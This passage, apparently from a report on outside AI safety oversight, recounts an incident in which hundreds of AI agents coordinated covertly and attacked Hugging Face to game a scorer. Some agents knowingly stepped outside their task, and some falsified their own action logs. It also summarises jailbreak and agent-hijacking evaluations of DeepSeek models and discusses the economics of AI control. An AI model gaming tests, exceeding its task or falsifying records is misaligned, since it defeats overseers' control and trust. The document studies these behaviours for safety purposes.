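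OpenAI had not known that it was responsible either. It first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI staff to suspicious activity by AI agents inside the company. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and warned Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

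Outsiders also had to rely on OpenAI for the history of the incident. Its agents had been leaving each other messages in an internal software store since May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were using the store to communicate, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Heavy activity by the agents knocked the store offline on 4 July, and OpenAI found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. The company made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The managers responsible for responding to incidents had not understood the significance of the agents' messages. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered a faster response.

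### What METR and Redwood Research learned from the records

OpenAI then invited two METR researchers and Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The three investigators read records of about 1,300 agent runs, including the agents' written reasoning, and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They also had a copy of the main message board.

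About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them for getting the answers improperly. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face inferred instead that they wanted to steal the answers, and only the agents' messages and reasoning could have revealed which motive they had.

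The records also showed that agents had researched ways to falsify the logs of their own actions. About 7% of the runs contained some successful falsification, all of it apparently small-scale testing. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. For anyone worried about schemers, these findings matter more than the details of the break-in. Hugging Face's original disclosure included none of them.

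The investigators still had much less than METR had asked for in July. They had transcripts and interviews but could not run the main model, which OpenAI had shut down and made inaccessible even to its own researchers. They did not study its training. The agreed questions also excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the investigation's general scope and terms. The investigators report no important redactions beyond those they describe.

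The investigators substantially revised their report after OpenAI gave them more transcripts. On the first two visits, they had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that this set was incomplete, and on the third visit OpenAI gave them another 1,196, chosen because the agents had used the message board. The two sets partly overlapped. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the agents' activity on the board. Because some transcripts had gaps, they thought the collection contained a little over 90% of the activity itself.

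The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and often judged the agents too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. They also acknowledged that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

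### If OpenAI had refused

Without OpenAI's help, Hugging Face would still have known what the attacker did to its systems. It would probably have suspected OpenAI, because it had found the name of one of the company's servers. Hugging Face might also have guessed at the motive, since five datasets that the attacker opened appeared to relate to hacking tests. But it could not have told from the server name whether the attacker was an OpenAI employee, a criminal who had broken into OpenAI, or an AI agent acting without permission.

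The number of agents, their messages, their mistaken belief about the scorer, their attempts to falsify records, and the warnings of May and June would all have stayed inside OpenAI. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, and a court might eventually have ordered OpenAI to hand over records. But that would have taken much longer than six days in an office with helpful staff, and investigators would have needed to know what to ask for.

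A bottom-tier company might well have got as far as OpenAI did on 20 July. Ordinary security monitoring raised the alert, and any company has selfish reasons to stop intruders in its own network. But after repairing the damage, it would have no employee whose job was to find out why hundreds of agents had joined in. It might never read the transcripts that could show why, and might not keep them long enough for anyone else to read.

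## Outside safety assessments of DeepSeek's released models

In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. Security companies, universities, a Chinese telecoms company and two Western government institutes have since tested R1 and its successors, including V4 Pro, released in April 2026.

Their tests measured different things that are easy to confuse. Refusal tests measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud. Capability tests measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a company's network, when a tester tells it to. Misalignment tests check for unintended aims, for instance by measuring whether a model lies about work it hasn't done.

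A model can do badly on one of these and well on another. A chatbot that explains a crime to a criminal is doing what its user wants, so the answer isn't evidence of hidden aims. A model with hidden aims would have good reason to refuse, because refusing helps it earn its developers' trust. Refusal rates are therefore weak evidence about the risk of losing control of AI, but the early studies of DeepSeek mostly measured refusals.

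### The first tests of R1

Within weeks of R1's release, Cisco's security company Robust Intelligence and the University of Pennsylvania tested it on 50 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a public collection. R1 blocked none of them. Dyos (2025) reported the result for Fortune in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*. The test was small, so even if the prompts were a random sample of such attacks, R1 might have blocked up to about 6% of a larger set, but its safeguards would still be very weak.

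Researchers at China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company, ran what they describe as the first Chinese-language safety test of DeepSeek's models. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) covers DeepSeek's R1 and V3, the second of which answers without a long chain of reasoning. The benchmark, CHiSafetyBench, follows a Chinese government safety standard for generative AI. Part of it uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model recognises risky content, such as discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of official values. The rest consists of risky questions that a model should refuse, preferably with some responsible guidance.

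R1 answered 71.41% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and V3 answered 84.17%. The best of the older Chinese models used for comparison, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B, scored 91.13%. DeepSeek's models did worst on discrimination, where R1 got about half the questions right. R1 refused 67.60% of the risky questions and V3 refused 59.83%, compared with 77.71% for the best comparison model.

R1 was less dangerous on this test than these refusal rates suggest. It failed to refuse almost a third of the risky questions, but Zhang and colleagues found that none of its answers were harmful. V3 gave harmful answers 0.43% of the time.

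The questions mix safety with politics. One asks whether a person who posts "evidence" that a disputed reef in the South China Sea belongs to the Philippines is inciting secession. The benchmark's answer is yes, so V3's answer of no counted as a mistake. R1 recited the Chinese government's position without choosing an option. Another question asks which of four actions might promote extremism, and both models chose the option of refusing to make violent extremist videos. R1's explanation suggests that it misread the option as a statement of the law. The mistakes on these two questions have little to do with whether people can control an AI system.

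### The whole series in two languages

A few weeks later, researchers from Beihang University, two other universities and the laboratory of the Chinese security company 360 tested more of DeepSeek's models. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) covers R1, V3, a model that answers questions about images, and a model that generates images.

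For R1 and V3, the testers wrote 3,100 test requests in Chinese and English, based on the same government standard that China Unicom used. Two AI models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, judged the answers, and people checked a sample. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers when the testers did not try to get round the safeguards.

| Subject of the request | V3, Chinese | V3, English | R1, Chinese | R1, English |
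|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 4.5 | 9.9 | 14.8 | 59.5 |
| Discrimination | 14.1 | 21.1 | 27.3 | 54.3 |
| Commercial misconduct | 12.4 | 11.2 | 28.0 | 69.0 |
| Infringement of rights | 6.1 | 9.4 | 19.7 | 66.1 |

Ying and colleagues report that the two models gave unsafe answers more often in English than in Chinese, by an average of 21.7 percentage points. The gap was about 40 points for R1 and less than 4 for V3, so a company that tested R1 only in Chinese could have missed most of the problem.

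They then added jailbreaks to 1,000 requests. V3, which had been safer than R1 on plain requests, was now less safe. It gave unsafe answers 95% to 100% of the time in many categories, while R1 mostly did so 80% to 90% of the time in Chinese and 85% to 95% in English.

The researchers suspect that R1's visible reasoning makes it riskier, even under attack. Their results for plain requests fit this idea, but their results for attacks on R1 and V3 are evidence against it. R1 also had training that V3 lacked, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of showing the reasoning.

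Their comparison with other Chinese models is more useful. Tencent's Hunyuan gave unsafe answers to only 1.9% of the attacks on average. A Chinese developer could therefore avoid DeepSeek's weakness in early 2025, though Tencent may have done so with filters outside the model.

The image tests show how a lack of capability can be mistaken for safety. DeepSeek-VL2, which answers questions about pictures, gave few unsafe answers to some of the attacks. The researchers read its output and found that it had often produced meaningless strings of characters, which the AI judge had marked as safe. A more capable version with the same safeguards might have scored worse.

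DeepSeek's image generator, Janus-Pro-7B, produced unsafe images for an average of 43.7% of prompts, close to the 39.9% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a popular rival. The difference was much larger on sexual content, where Janus-Pro produced unsafe images for 74% of prompts and Stable Diffusion for 47%. Janus-Pro did slightly better on hate, harassment and self-harm.

### The American evaluation of September 2025

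The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests AI models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, R1, its May update R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with four American models, OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results of 19 benchmarks.

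R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, but with a common jailbreak it responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Like most of the earlier tests, this one measured refusals, but it usefully compared DeepSeek's models with American ones.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an outsider plants instructions that divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those running on the leading American models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

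The ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, which the summary omits. DeepSeek's agents would have followed about 12% of the malicious instructions if the American agents followed 1%, but nearly all of them if the American agents followed 8%. A hijacked agent acts against its user's wishes, but its aim comes from the attacker, so hijacking isn't evidence of the kind of misalignment that worries people about schemers.

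The capability results were less dramatic, though the best American model still beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

### What the testers wanted to find

CAISI has an interest in the outcome. The White House's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate advanced Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The summary also claims that American models are cheaper. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), that claim is based on GPT-5 mini, which cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for the same results.

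CAISI's later work makes its assessments harder to dismiss as advocacy. In May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, a finding the Commerce Secretary probably did not welcome.

Security companies have a commercial interest in these assessments. Cisco sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits when customers worry about those systems. Enkrypt AI, which also reported serious faults in R1, offered a "safety-aligned" version of the model, judging by the title of the page that Zhang and colleagues cite for its findings. China Unicom also later published repaired models. A financial interest gives a company a reason to choose the test with the most alarming result, though it doesn't make the test wrong.

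Political interests affect what counts as a safe answer. China Unicom marked V3 down for saying that a post supporting the Philippine claim was not incitement to secession. CAISI marked DeepSeek's models down for repeating inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. A model could hardly satisfy both testers on questions about Chinese territory, and a single safety score that included such questions would mostly reflect the tester's country.

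However, laboratories at a Chinese and an American security company and the US government's CAISI all found that DeepSeek's safeguards failed under attack. The Chinese researchers had little reason to help the US government make its case, so their findings are better evidence than CAISI's alone.

The assessors' interests may also explain what they left out. A security vendor wants to know about misuse, because customers will pay to prevent it, and a government wants to know whether a rival's models are catching up. Neither has the same motive to spend months looking for hidden aims in a model.

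### How capable V4 Pro is

By 2026 capability mattered more, because DeepSeek's newest model, V4 Pro, was much better at hacking than R1. CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the best American models.

DeepSeek's own figures suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on one science benchmark, so it had no sign of a faulty set-up. The two evaluations differed mainly in which benchmarks they used. V4 Pro looked competitive on those DeepSeek had chosen to report and worse on several it had not, including two whose questions are not public. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing any results, and DeepSeek benefits from a flattering comparison.

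CAISI combined the benchmarks with a statistical method from school testing. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

On CAISI's published scale, every 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

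V4 Pro's abilities are more uneven than this single number shows. It scored 97% on one set of mathematics problems, close to GPT-5.5's 100%. On difficult hacking challenges it scored 32%, against 71% for GPT-5.5, though CAISI estimated the 32% from a subset of the tasks. The hacking score is more relevant than the average to someone worried about cyberattacks.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, says that V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 perform like the best closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025, AISI had found a gap of six to ten months.

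The headline range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. AISI gave both models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was less than seven months older. V4 Pro fell short of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking. DeepSeek's lag on long attacks was therefore probably more than seven months.

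AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it had only a few networks to test on. It could not tell whether a model had stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan. The networks also had no defenders. However, AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so its results probably understate their abilities slightly.

V4 Pro's low price partly offset its weakness. At advertised prices, one long run on the simulated network cost an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.5, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help if the model sometimes succeeds, but they may not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

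Comparing countries can also distract from the danger. CNAS (2026), a think-tank report on Chinese AI, argues for assessing what Chinese systems can do in absolute terms, because their lag behind American models is a poor measure of that. It says these systems can already contribute meaningfully to offensive hacking. The same reasoning applies to open-weight models generally, since a successful attack on a hospital with outdated software is just as harmful if the attacker used last year's technology.

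V4 Pro was soon no longer among the leading open models. A joint British and American test found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, outperformed GLM-5.2 at offensive hacking but was still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

V4 Pro's safeguards did little to limit these abilities. AISI's testers easily got past its occasional refusals. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), of the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, found in *Security Stress Test* that V4 Pro refused every direct request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or terrorism, but that their attacks on its safeguards succeeded 98% to 100% of the time.

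### The missing tests of misalignment

None of these results shows whether DeepSeek's models have aims of their own. The table compares what the testers looked for.

| Tester | DeepSeek models | Refusals and security | Dangerous capability | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania | R1 | Yes | No | No |
| China Unicom, Zhang and colleagues | R1, V3 | Yes | No | No |
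| Beihang, 360 and others, Ying and colleagues | R1, V3 and two image models | Yes | No | No |
| CAISI in 2025, as summarised by NIST | R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | Yes | Hacking | None reported |
| CAISI in May 2026 | V4 Pro | No | Hacking | No |
| AISI | V4 Pro | In passing | Hacking | No |
| FAR.AI, Struppek and colleagues | V4 Pro | Yes | In passing | No |

*SayDo* (2026) tested models in settings that ranged from ordinary chat to control of a simulated robot, and recorded how often a model's written reasoning showed that it suspected a test. The reasoning of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash showed this suspicion in 255 of 660 hazardous episodes (39%). Another way of judging the same episodes gave 42%.

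The rate depended heavily on the setting. V4.1 Flash showed suspicion in 61% of the hazardous episodes where it only had to imagine a situation in chat, 29% of those in the robot simulation, and 9% of those where it controlled the robot through text. In the imagined chats, it was even more suspicious of harmless tasks, at 80%, so danger was not the main trigger. The artificial questions seem to have made the model suspect a test.

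A well-aligned model could recognise a test without scheming. But if a model often recognises tests in a chat window, its refusals there are weaker evidence of what it would do as an agent with real work, so the good results of other studies are less reassuring. The true rate of suspicion could also be higher, since a model may not write down everything that affects its answer.

Outsiders could investigate this further without DeepSeek's help by comparing the model's internal activity with and without signs that it is being tested. They could also give the model an impossible task and see whether it admits failure or fakes a result. They mainly need computing power and a reason to study this question instead of running another jailbreak test.

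### How China Unicom repaired R1

Because the weights were public, outsiders could also try to fix the problems they had found. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes how China Unicom's team did this. The team worked on R1 and its six distilled versions, which are smaller models that DeepSeek made by training existing Alibaba and Meta models on 800,000 examples so that they would reason more like R1. The smallest had 1.5 billion parameters, compared with R1's 671 billion.

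The team first checked how distillation had affected the six small models. It then trained them further on about 50,000 examples of its own. Some showed safe answers on subjects such as discrimination, and others contained step-by-step reasoning so that the models would keep their ability to reason. The table gives the averages for the six models on CHiSafetyBench.

| Measure | Before distillation | DeepSeek's distilled versions | After China Unicom's retraining |
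|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised risky content | 76.17% | 74.00% | 83.12% |
| Refused risky questions | 60.65% | 59.36% | 66.92% |
| Gave responsible guidance | 55.58% | 50.65% | 65.88% |
| Gave harmful answers | 5.58% | 3.13% | 1.55% |

DeepSeek's distillation had reduced the models' ability to recognise risks and give responsible guidance, but had also made harmful answers rarer. The retraining improved all four measures and left the models better than they were before distillation.

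R1 itself improved most, recognising about 92% of the risky content, up from 71%, and refusing 81% of the risky questions, up from 68%. Across all seven models, refusals rose from 60.54% to 68.93%. The text of the paper gives this gain as 18.39 points, but its table shows 8.39.

The repair had little effect on the models' reasoning ability. Zhang and colleagues report drops of at most 3.1% on a mathematics test and 1.8% on a science test, and one model gained 5% in science. All the models got worse at programming, by 0.3% to 4.1%. A developer that competes on programming benchmarks might care about losing 4%, but most users would probably not notice.

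The scores may overstate how much safer the models became. China Unicom's team chose the training examples and then tested the models on the benchmark from its own earlier study, which covers many of the same subjects. The paper reports no tests in English, where R1 had been weakest, or with the jailbreaks that had defeated it. R1's largest gain, 72 points, was in recognising incitement to separatism. This is an improvement by the standards of Chinese law, but CAISI might have counted some of the new answers against the model.

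China Unicom released the repaired models publicly, so a company in China that wanted a more cautious R1 could download one the same day. But the repair changed only these copies, not DeepSeek's own app or its next model, and criminals could still use the original. Outsiders could not make such repairs if a leading developer kept its models closed.

### Whether DeepSeek changed anything

DeepSeek could have used outsiders' findings by fixing the faults they reported or by copying their repair. Test results for its later models are mixed.

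DeepSeek's models seem to have become better at refusing direct harmful requests. In early 2025, R1 gave unsafe answers to more than half of the direct English requests in every category that Ying and colleagues scored. In 2026, V4 Pro refused all of FAR.AI's direct requests. But the two sets of requests are very different. FAR.AI asked about weapons and terrorism, while Ying and colleagues also asked about discrimination and business ethics. R1 might therefore have refused a larger share of FAR.AI's requests than it did of theirs.

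DeepSeek's models show no clear improvement in resisting attacks. Attack success rates were 100% for R1 in early 2025, 94% for R1-0528 that September, and at least 98% for V4 Pro in 2026. Each tester used its own requests and attacks, so the small differences between these rates are not meaningful. CAISI also rated V3.1 as less secure than R1-0528, which DeepSeek had released about three months earlier.

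The best evidence about DeepSeek's response comes from one known weakness. One of FAR.AI's attacks had been public on social media since V3.2, the model before V4, and Struppek and colleagues found that it still worked on V4 Pro without changes. DeepSeek either didn't know about the attack, tried to block it and failed, or didn't think it was worth blocking.

DeepSeek evidently has people who can test models carefully. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares two ways of searching for information, using 869 questions sorted by type and difficulty. Checking whether a published attack on the previous model still works on the new one would take far less work.

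Z.ai, another Chinese developer, did better with its open-weight model GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used V4 Pro for comparison and found that GLM-5.2 appeared more resistant to jailbreaks and hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. Z.ai has a team for this kind of product safety, which may have helped, though one comparison isn't enough to prove it. As with any open-weight model, users can still train its refusals away.

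FAR.AI attacked V4 Pro through DeepSeek's own online service rather than on a downloaded copy. DeepSeek cannot recall or repair the copies that people have already downloaded, which gives it a partial excuse, but it can add a filter to its own service or replace the model there whenever it likes.

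## When a reckless developer would adopt an outsider's technique

Suppose a university group works out how to keep advanced AI under human control and posts complete, correct instructions online. The leading developer could start following them tomorrow, but nobody at the company has the job of reading safety research, so its engineers leave the paper unread along with thousands of others. One of them might come across it and mention it to a manager, who would ask what it would cost and which deadlines it would affect. If the engineer can't say what the company would gain, the manager will probably drop the idea. DeepSeek released V4 Pro with a weakness that had been public since its previous model, and fixing a known weakness is a much smaller request than changing how a company trains its models.

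*Don't just aim for frontier labs* argues that every organisation that adopts AI needs people directly responsible for its safety and security. A developer without such people has to adopt an outsider's technique through some other route.

### What outsiders can export

An exportable technique is a safety method that its inventors can publish and the leading developer can adopt without their help. It might be a program that checks AI agents' actions, or a training procedure that an ordinary engineer could carry out from the published instructions.

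Advice such as "monitor your agents" leaves a company to design and build the monitor itself. An evaluation finds a problem without fixing it. FAR.AI's attacks showed that V4 Pro had weak safeguards, but DeepSeek would still have had to work out how to strengthen them. China Unicom did repair R1, but only in its own copies. Its retraining method was easier to transfer than the repaired models, since DeepSeek could have applied the method to its next model.

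Rival companies may know the most useful techniques and be the least able to share them. Tan (2026) suspects that the big AI companies have alignment research they can never publish, because it would reveal too much about how they make their models capable. This is a guess, but post-training affects both a model's skills and its behaviour, so a detailed recipe for good behaviour could easily give away commercial secrets. University groups have fewer secrets to protect but less experience training the largest models.

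### What safety costs a developer

Safety measures take up a developer's money, computing power or time, or reduce performance, a burden researchers often call the alignment tax. According to markovial and Dakara, the researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with it. Companies and governments can become willing to bear the tax, or researchers can reduce it. A bottom-tier developer will accept only a very small tax for safety's sake, so outsiders who offer it techniques are relying mainly on reducing the tax.

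*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, whose author worked on OpenAI's early instruction-following models, divides alignment taxes into lost performance, development expenses and delay. Lost performance can be converted into computing power. For example, a safer model that must write two answers and keep the better one to match the original model needs twice as much computing power to run. Development expenses include researchers' time, computing power and payments to people who rate answers. The author roughly guessed that developing InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. The training delayed GPT-3's deployment by about nine months, but delayed later models by about three because the team could reuse data and code.

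Outsiders can most easily take over the work of developing a technique, because they can do it once and give it away. Their code and data may also shorten the delay. They can do less about running costs, which the developer pays every time someone uses the model, unless they find a method that needs less computing power. According to the same essay, customers can easily switch to a competitor's model, so being even 10% more expensive might lose a company many of them in the long run.

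A developer could keep running costs down by using expensive safeguards only where they matter most. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* notes that a safeguard that makes a task 100 times as expensive adds only about 10% to the total bill if the developer uses it for 0.1% of the work. A company that worries about a 10% price difference might still refuse, but at 0.01% of the work, the bill would rise by only about 1%. However, somebody has to choose the risky tasks, and a careless company might protect a customer's database, where a mistake would cause complaints, but not the agents helping to train its next model.

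### The adoption condition

Shlegeris argued that the ten concerned employees he describes could only use techniques that take few resources and require little of colleagues. The ten could still use a complicated technique if they kept the complexity within their own team. This was one reason he was interested in AI control, which means safeguards that should prevent serious harm even if a model is misaligned.

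Both conditions get stricter when the ten are gone. No team is left to absorb the complexity, so it falls on someone with a product to ship. Nobody has even a small budget to spend on safety for its own sake, so the technique needs a business reason. The company will adopt it only if

S + R + pL > C.

S is the money the technique saves in complaints, fines and lawsuits, and R is the extra revenue it brings in. C is the technique's full cost, including the time someone spends finding and understanding it. L is what the company thinks it would lose in a catastrophe, and p is how much it believes the technique lowers the chance of one.

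A reckless developer does not count the benefit to the rest of the world when deciding whether to adopt a technique. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly notes that AI companies in general have less incentive to prevent harm that is spread out, delayed or hard to trace. Many of the people harmed are not customers. For example, someone who appears in a fake sexual image may never have used the model that made it.

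In an invented example, a filter would stop a company's AI agents from damaging other people's computer systems. It would cost the company $5 million to build and run, save it $3 million in complaints and legal risk, and prevent $200 million of damage to strangers. The company considers only its own costs and savings, so it rejects the filter. Outsiders then publish tested code and data that cut the company's cost to $1 million. The company still ignores the damage to strangers, but it adopts the filter because it now gains $2 million by doing so.

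The outsiders succeeded in this example because most of the cost was in development. If the filter had cost $4 million just to run, the company would have rejected it even with free code. The outsiders could also lose to a filter that prevents less damage but saves the company more money. If another filter cost the same $1 million and prevented only $20 million of damage, but saved the company $4 million by catching the mistakes customers complain about most, the company would choose that one. Even when a technique is profitable, managers with billions of dollars in revenue may not bother with a gain of $2 million.

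The pL term is nearly zero at a bottom-tier company because its leaders don't believe in the danger, but a little belief would change that. If they thought a catastrophe would destroy a company worth $1 trillion, and a technique lowered the chance of it by one in 100,000, the technique would be worth $10 million to them. Convincing evidence of risk could therefore do more to get a technique adopted than free code. But the leaders might also think that if they held back, a rival would cause the same catastrophe, in which case the technique would be worth nothing to them.

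In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Shlegeris warns against assuming that companies choose the measures that give the most safety for the sacrifice required. A company under pressure will try to satisfy regulators, staff or the public, who may have different ideas about what is safe. Whether a technique is easy to explain and verify can then matter more than how much the company must sacrifice to use it. He still expects techniques that require little sacrifice to be reasonably likely to matter, but says he has become less keen on this approach since writing *Ten people on the inside*, and now prefers to push companies towards bigger sacrifices.

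### Defaults in shared software

A company can also adopt a technique without seeking it out. AI developers build on a lot of software they did not write, and the maintainers of that software choose its default settings. PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models, has a function that loads saved models from files. Under the old default, a malicious file could run any code it contained. An intern at ByteDance had used this kind of trick to attack the training of large models. The PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki announced in *BC-Breaking Change* that from version 2.6 the function would load only approved kinds of data by default.

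After this change, companies that had never thought about malicious files got the protection by updating their software, and only those that wanted the old behaviour had to change a setting. The switch broke some existing code, but PyTorch had shown warnings since version 2.4, and the error message generally included instructions. The file format Safetensors also makes it safer to share models. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* quotes a description of it as a de facto standard for distributing open-weight models.

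These defaults protect developers from malicious people, not misaligned AI. A comparable default for loss of control might be for an agent-building toolkit to record every action an agent takes unless the user turns recording off. The toolkit's maintainers would have to decide that the benefit was worth the storage, but they would not need the leading developer's agreement. Still, a company with the most advanced agents may build its own tools, which public defaults would not affect.

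### Public training data

Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, so outsiders can try to influence a model by publishing text. Some researchers worry that models learn to behave badly from stories in which AI does so. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes several responses. A developer could filter out the harmful stories, though it would have to catch roughly 90% of them for this to work, or it could label stories as good or bad during training. Both need the developer's cooperation, but outsiders could flood the internet with stories about benevolent AI without it.

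In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Silverbook reports publishing a collection of 5,000 novels about a friendly, harmless AI. *Silicon Morality Plays*, a progress report on the project, says that AI wrote them. The project also plans stories about a new kind of angelic being, represented by the symbol ❖, in the hope that a model trained to identify with it would not pick up the usual ideas about dangerous AI.

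If the AI-written novels end up in a company's training data, the company spends almost nothing on them and may never know they are there. Removing them deliberately would take effort, but the company might remove them by accident, because developers try to filter out repetitive or low-quality text and thousands of AI-written novels could look like both. Even if the novels stay in, they would be a tiny part of the data, and later training could weaken their effect. The outsiders would also struggle to find out whether the novels had worked, because developers seldom publish what they trained on and a model might have become friendlier for other reasons.

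### Requirements from customers and insurers

A company that ignores researchers may listen to a large customer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how a customer's losses could affect a developer that faces no legal liability or reputational damage. In the paper's example, travel agencies use a chatbot built on a developer's model. The chatbot sometimes gives unqualified legal advice, which costs the agencies money. The developer can reduce these mistakes with extra training, which makes the model more valuable to the agencies and lets the developer negotiate higher fees.

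But the agencies keep part of the gain, so the developer may invest less in safety than would be best for the industry as a whole. Suppose a technique saves the agencies $3 million and bargaining gives the developer half of that. The developer would adopt the technique if it cost $1 million but not if it cost $2 million, even though the total gain would exceed the cost in both cases. Tsoy's model covers ordinary mistakes but not catastrophic risk. Customers have even less reason to pay for protection against an AI takeover, since each would bear only a small part of the harm.

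Insurers could make such requirements more uniform. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* describes how cyber insurers give applicants a long security questionnaire and charge less for good safeguards. The startup AIUC wants to do something similar for AI agents. AIUC's Kvist compared its standard, AIUC-1, to SOC 2, a security certification that helps startups win the trust of large customers (Fortune, 2025).

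Most insurers are not doing this yet. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) found that more than 60 American insurers had applied to exclude AI from their policies that year. State regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. A few insurers do cover AI, and some ask about a customer's safeguards first, but their policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million. Insurers also struggle to find out which models their customers use and whether customers really have the safeguards they claim.

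An insurer's requirement usually binds the company that uses an AI model, not its developer. CSIS notes that developers limit their liability in contracts, which leaves customers with much of the risk. The requirement would put pressure on the developer only if enough customers refused to buy models that didn't meet it. The requirement also concerns products that customers buy, so it might not affect a model the developer uses only internally.

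GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer AI cover worth billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry worked together, but that catastrophic risks, including loss of control, would need separate treatment. Insurers have good reason to prevent losses they would have to pay for, but much less reason to prevent a loss so large that it would bankrupt them many times over or leave nobody to make a claim.

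### Techniques that improve the product

One commenter on *Ten people on the inside* suggested safety measures that make the main product more useful, for instance by catching jailbreaks. Developers would accept these most readily, because R, the extra revenue, may cover the whole cost. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives the example of InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. GPT-3 was hard to use because it hadn't been trained to help users. Training it to follow instructions made it both better aligned, in the everyday sense, and easier to sell.

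For the same reason, a reckless developer might adopt a tool that catches agents deleting files without permission or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Customers dislike both, and fixing them might also remove some behaviour that would be dangerous in a more powerful system. But customers reward the removal of faults they can see. They would be happy with a scheming model that did its work well until it stopped hiding its aims, so a technique for detecting scheming would have no obvious effect on sales.

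### Whether a useful technique can leave everyone's work alone

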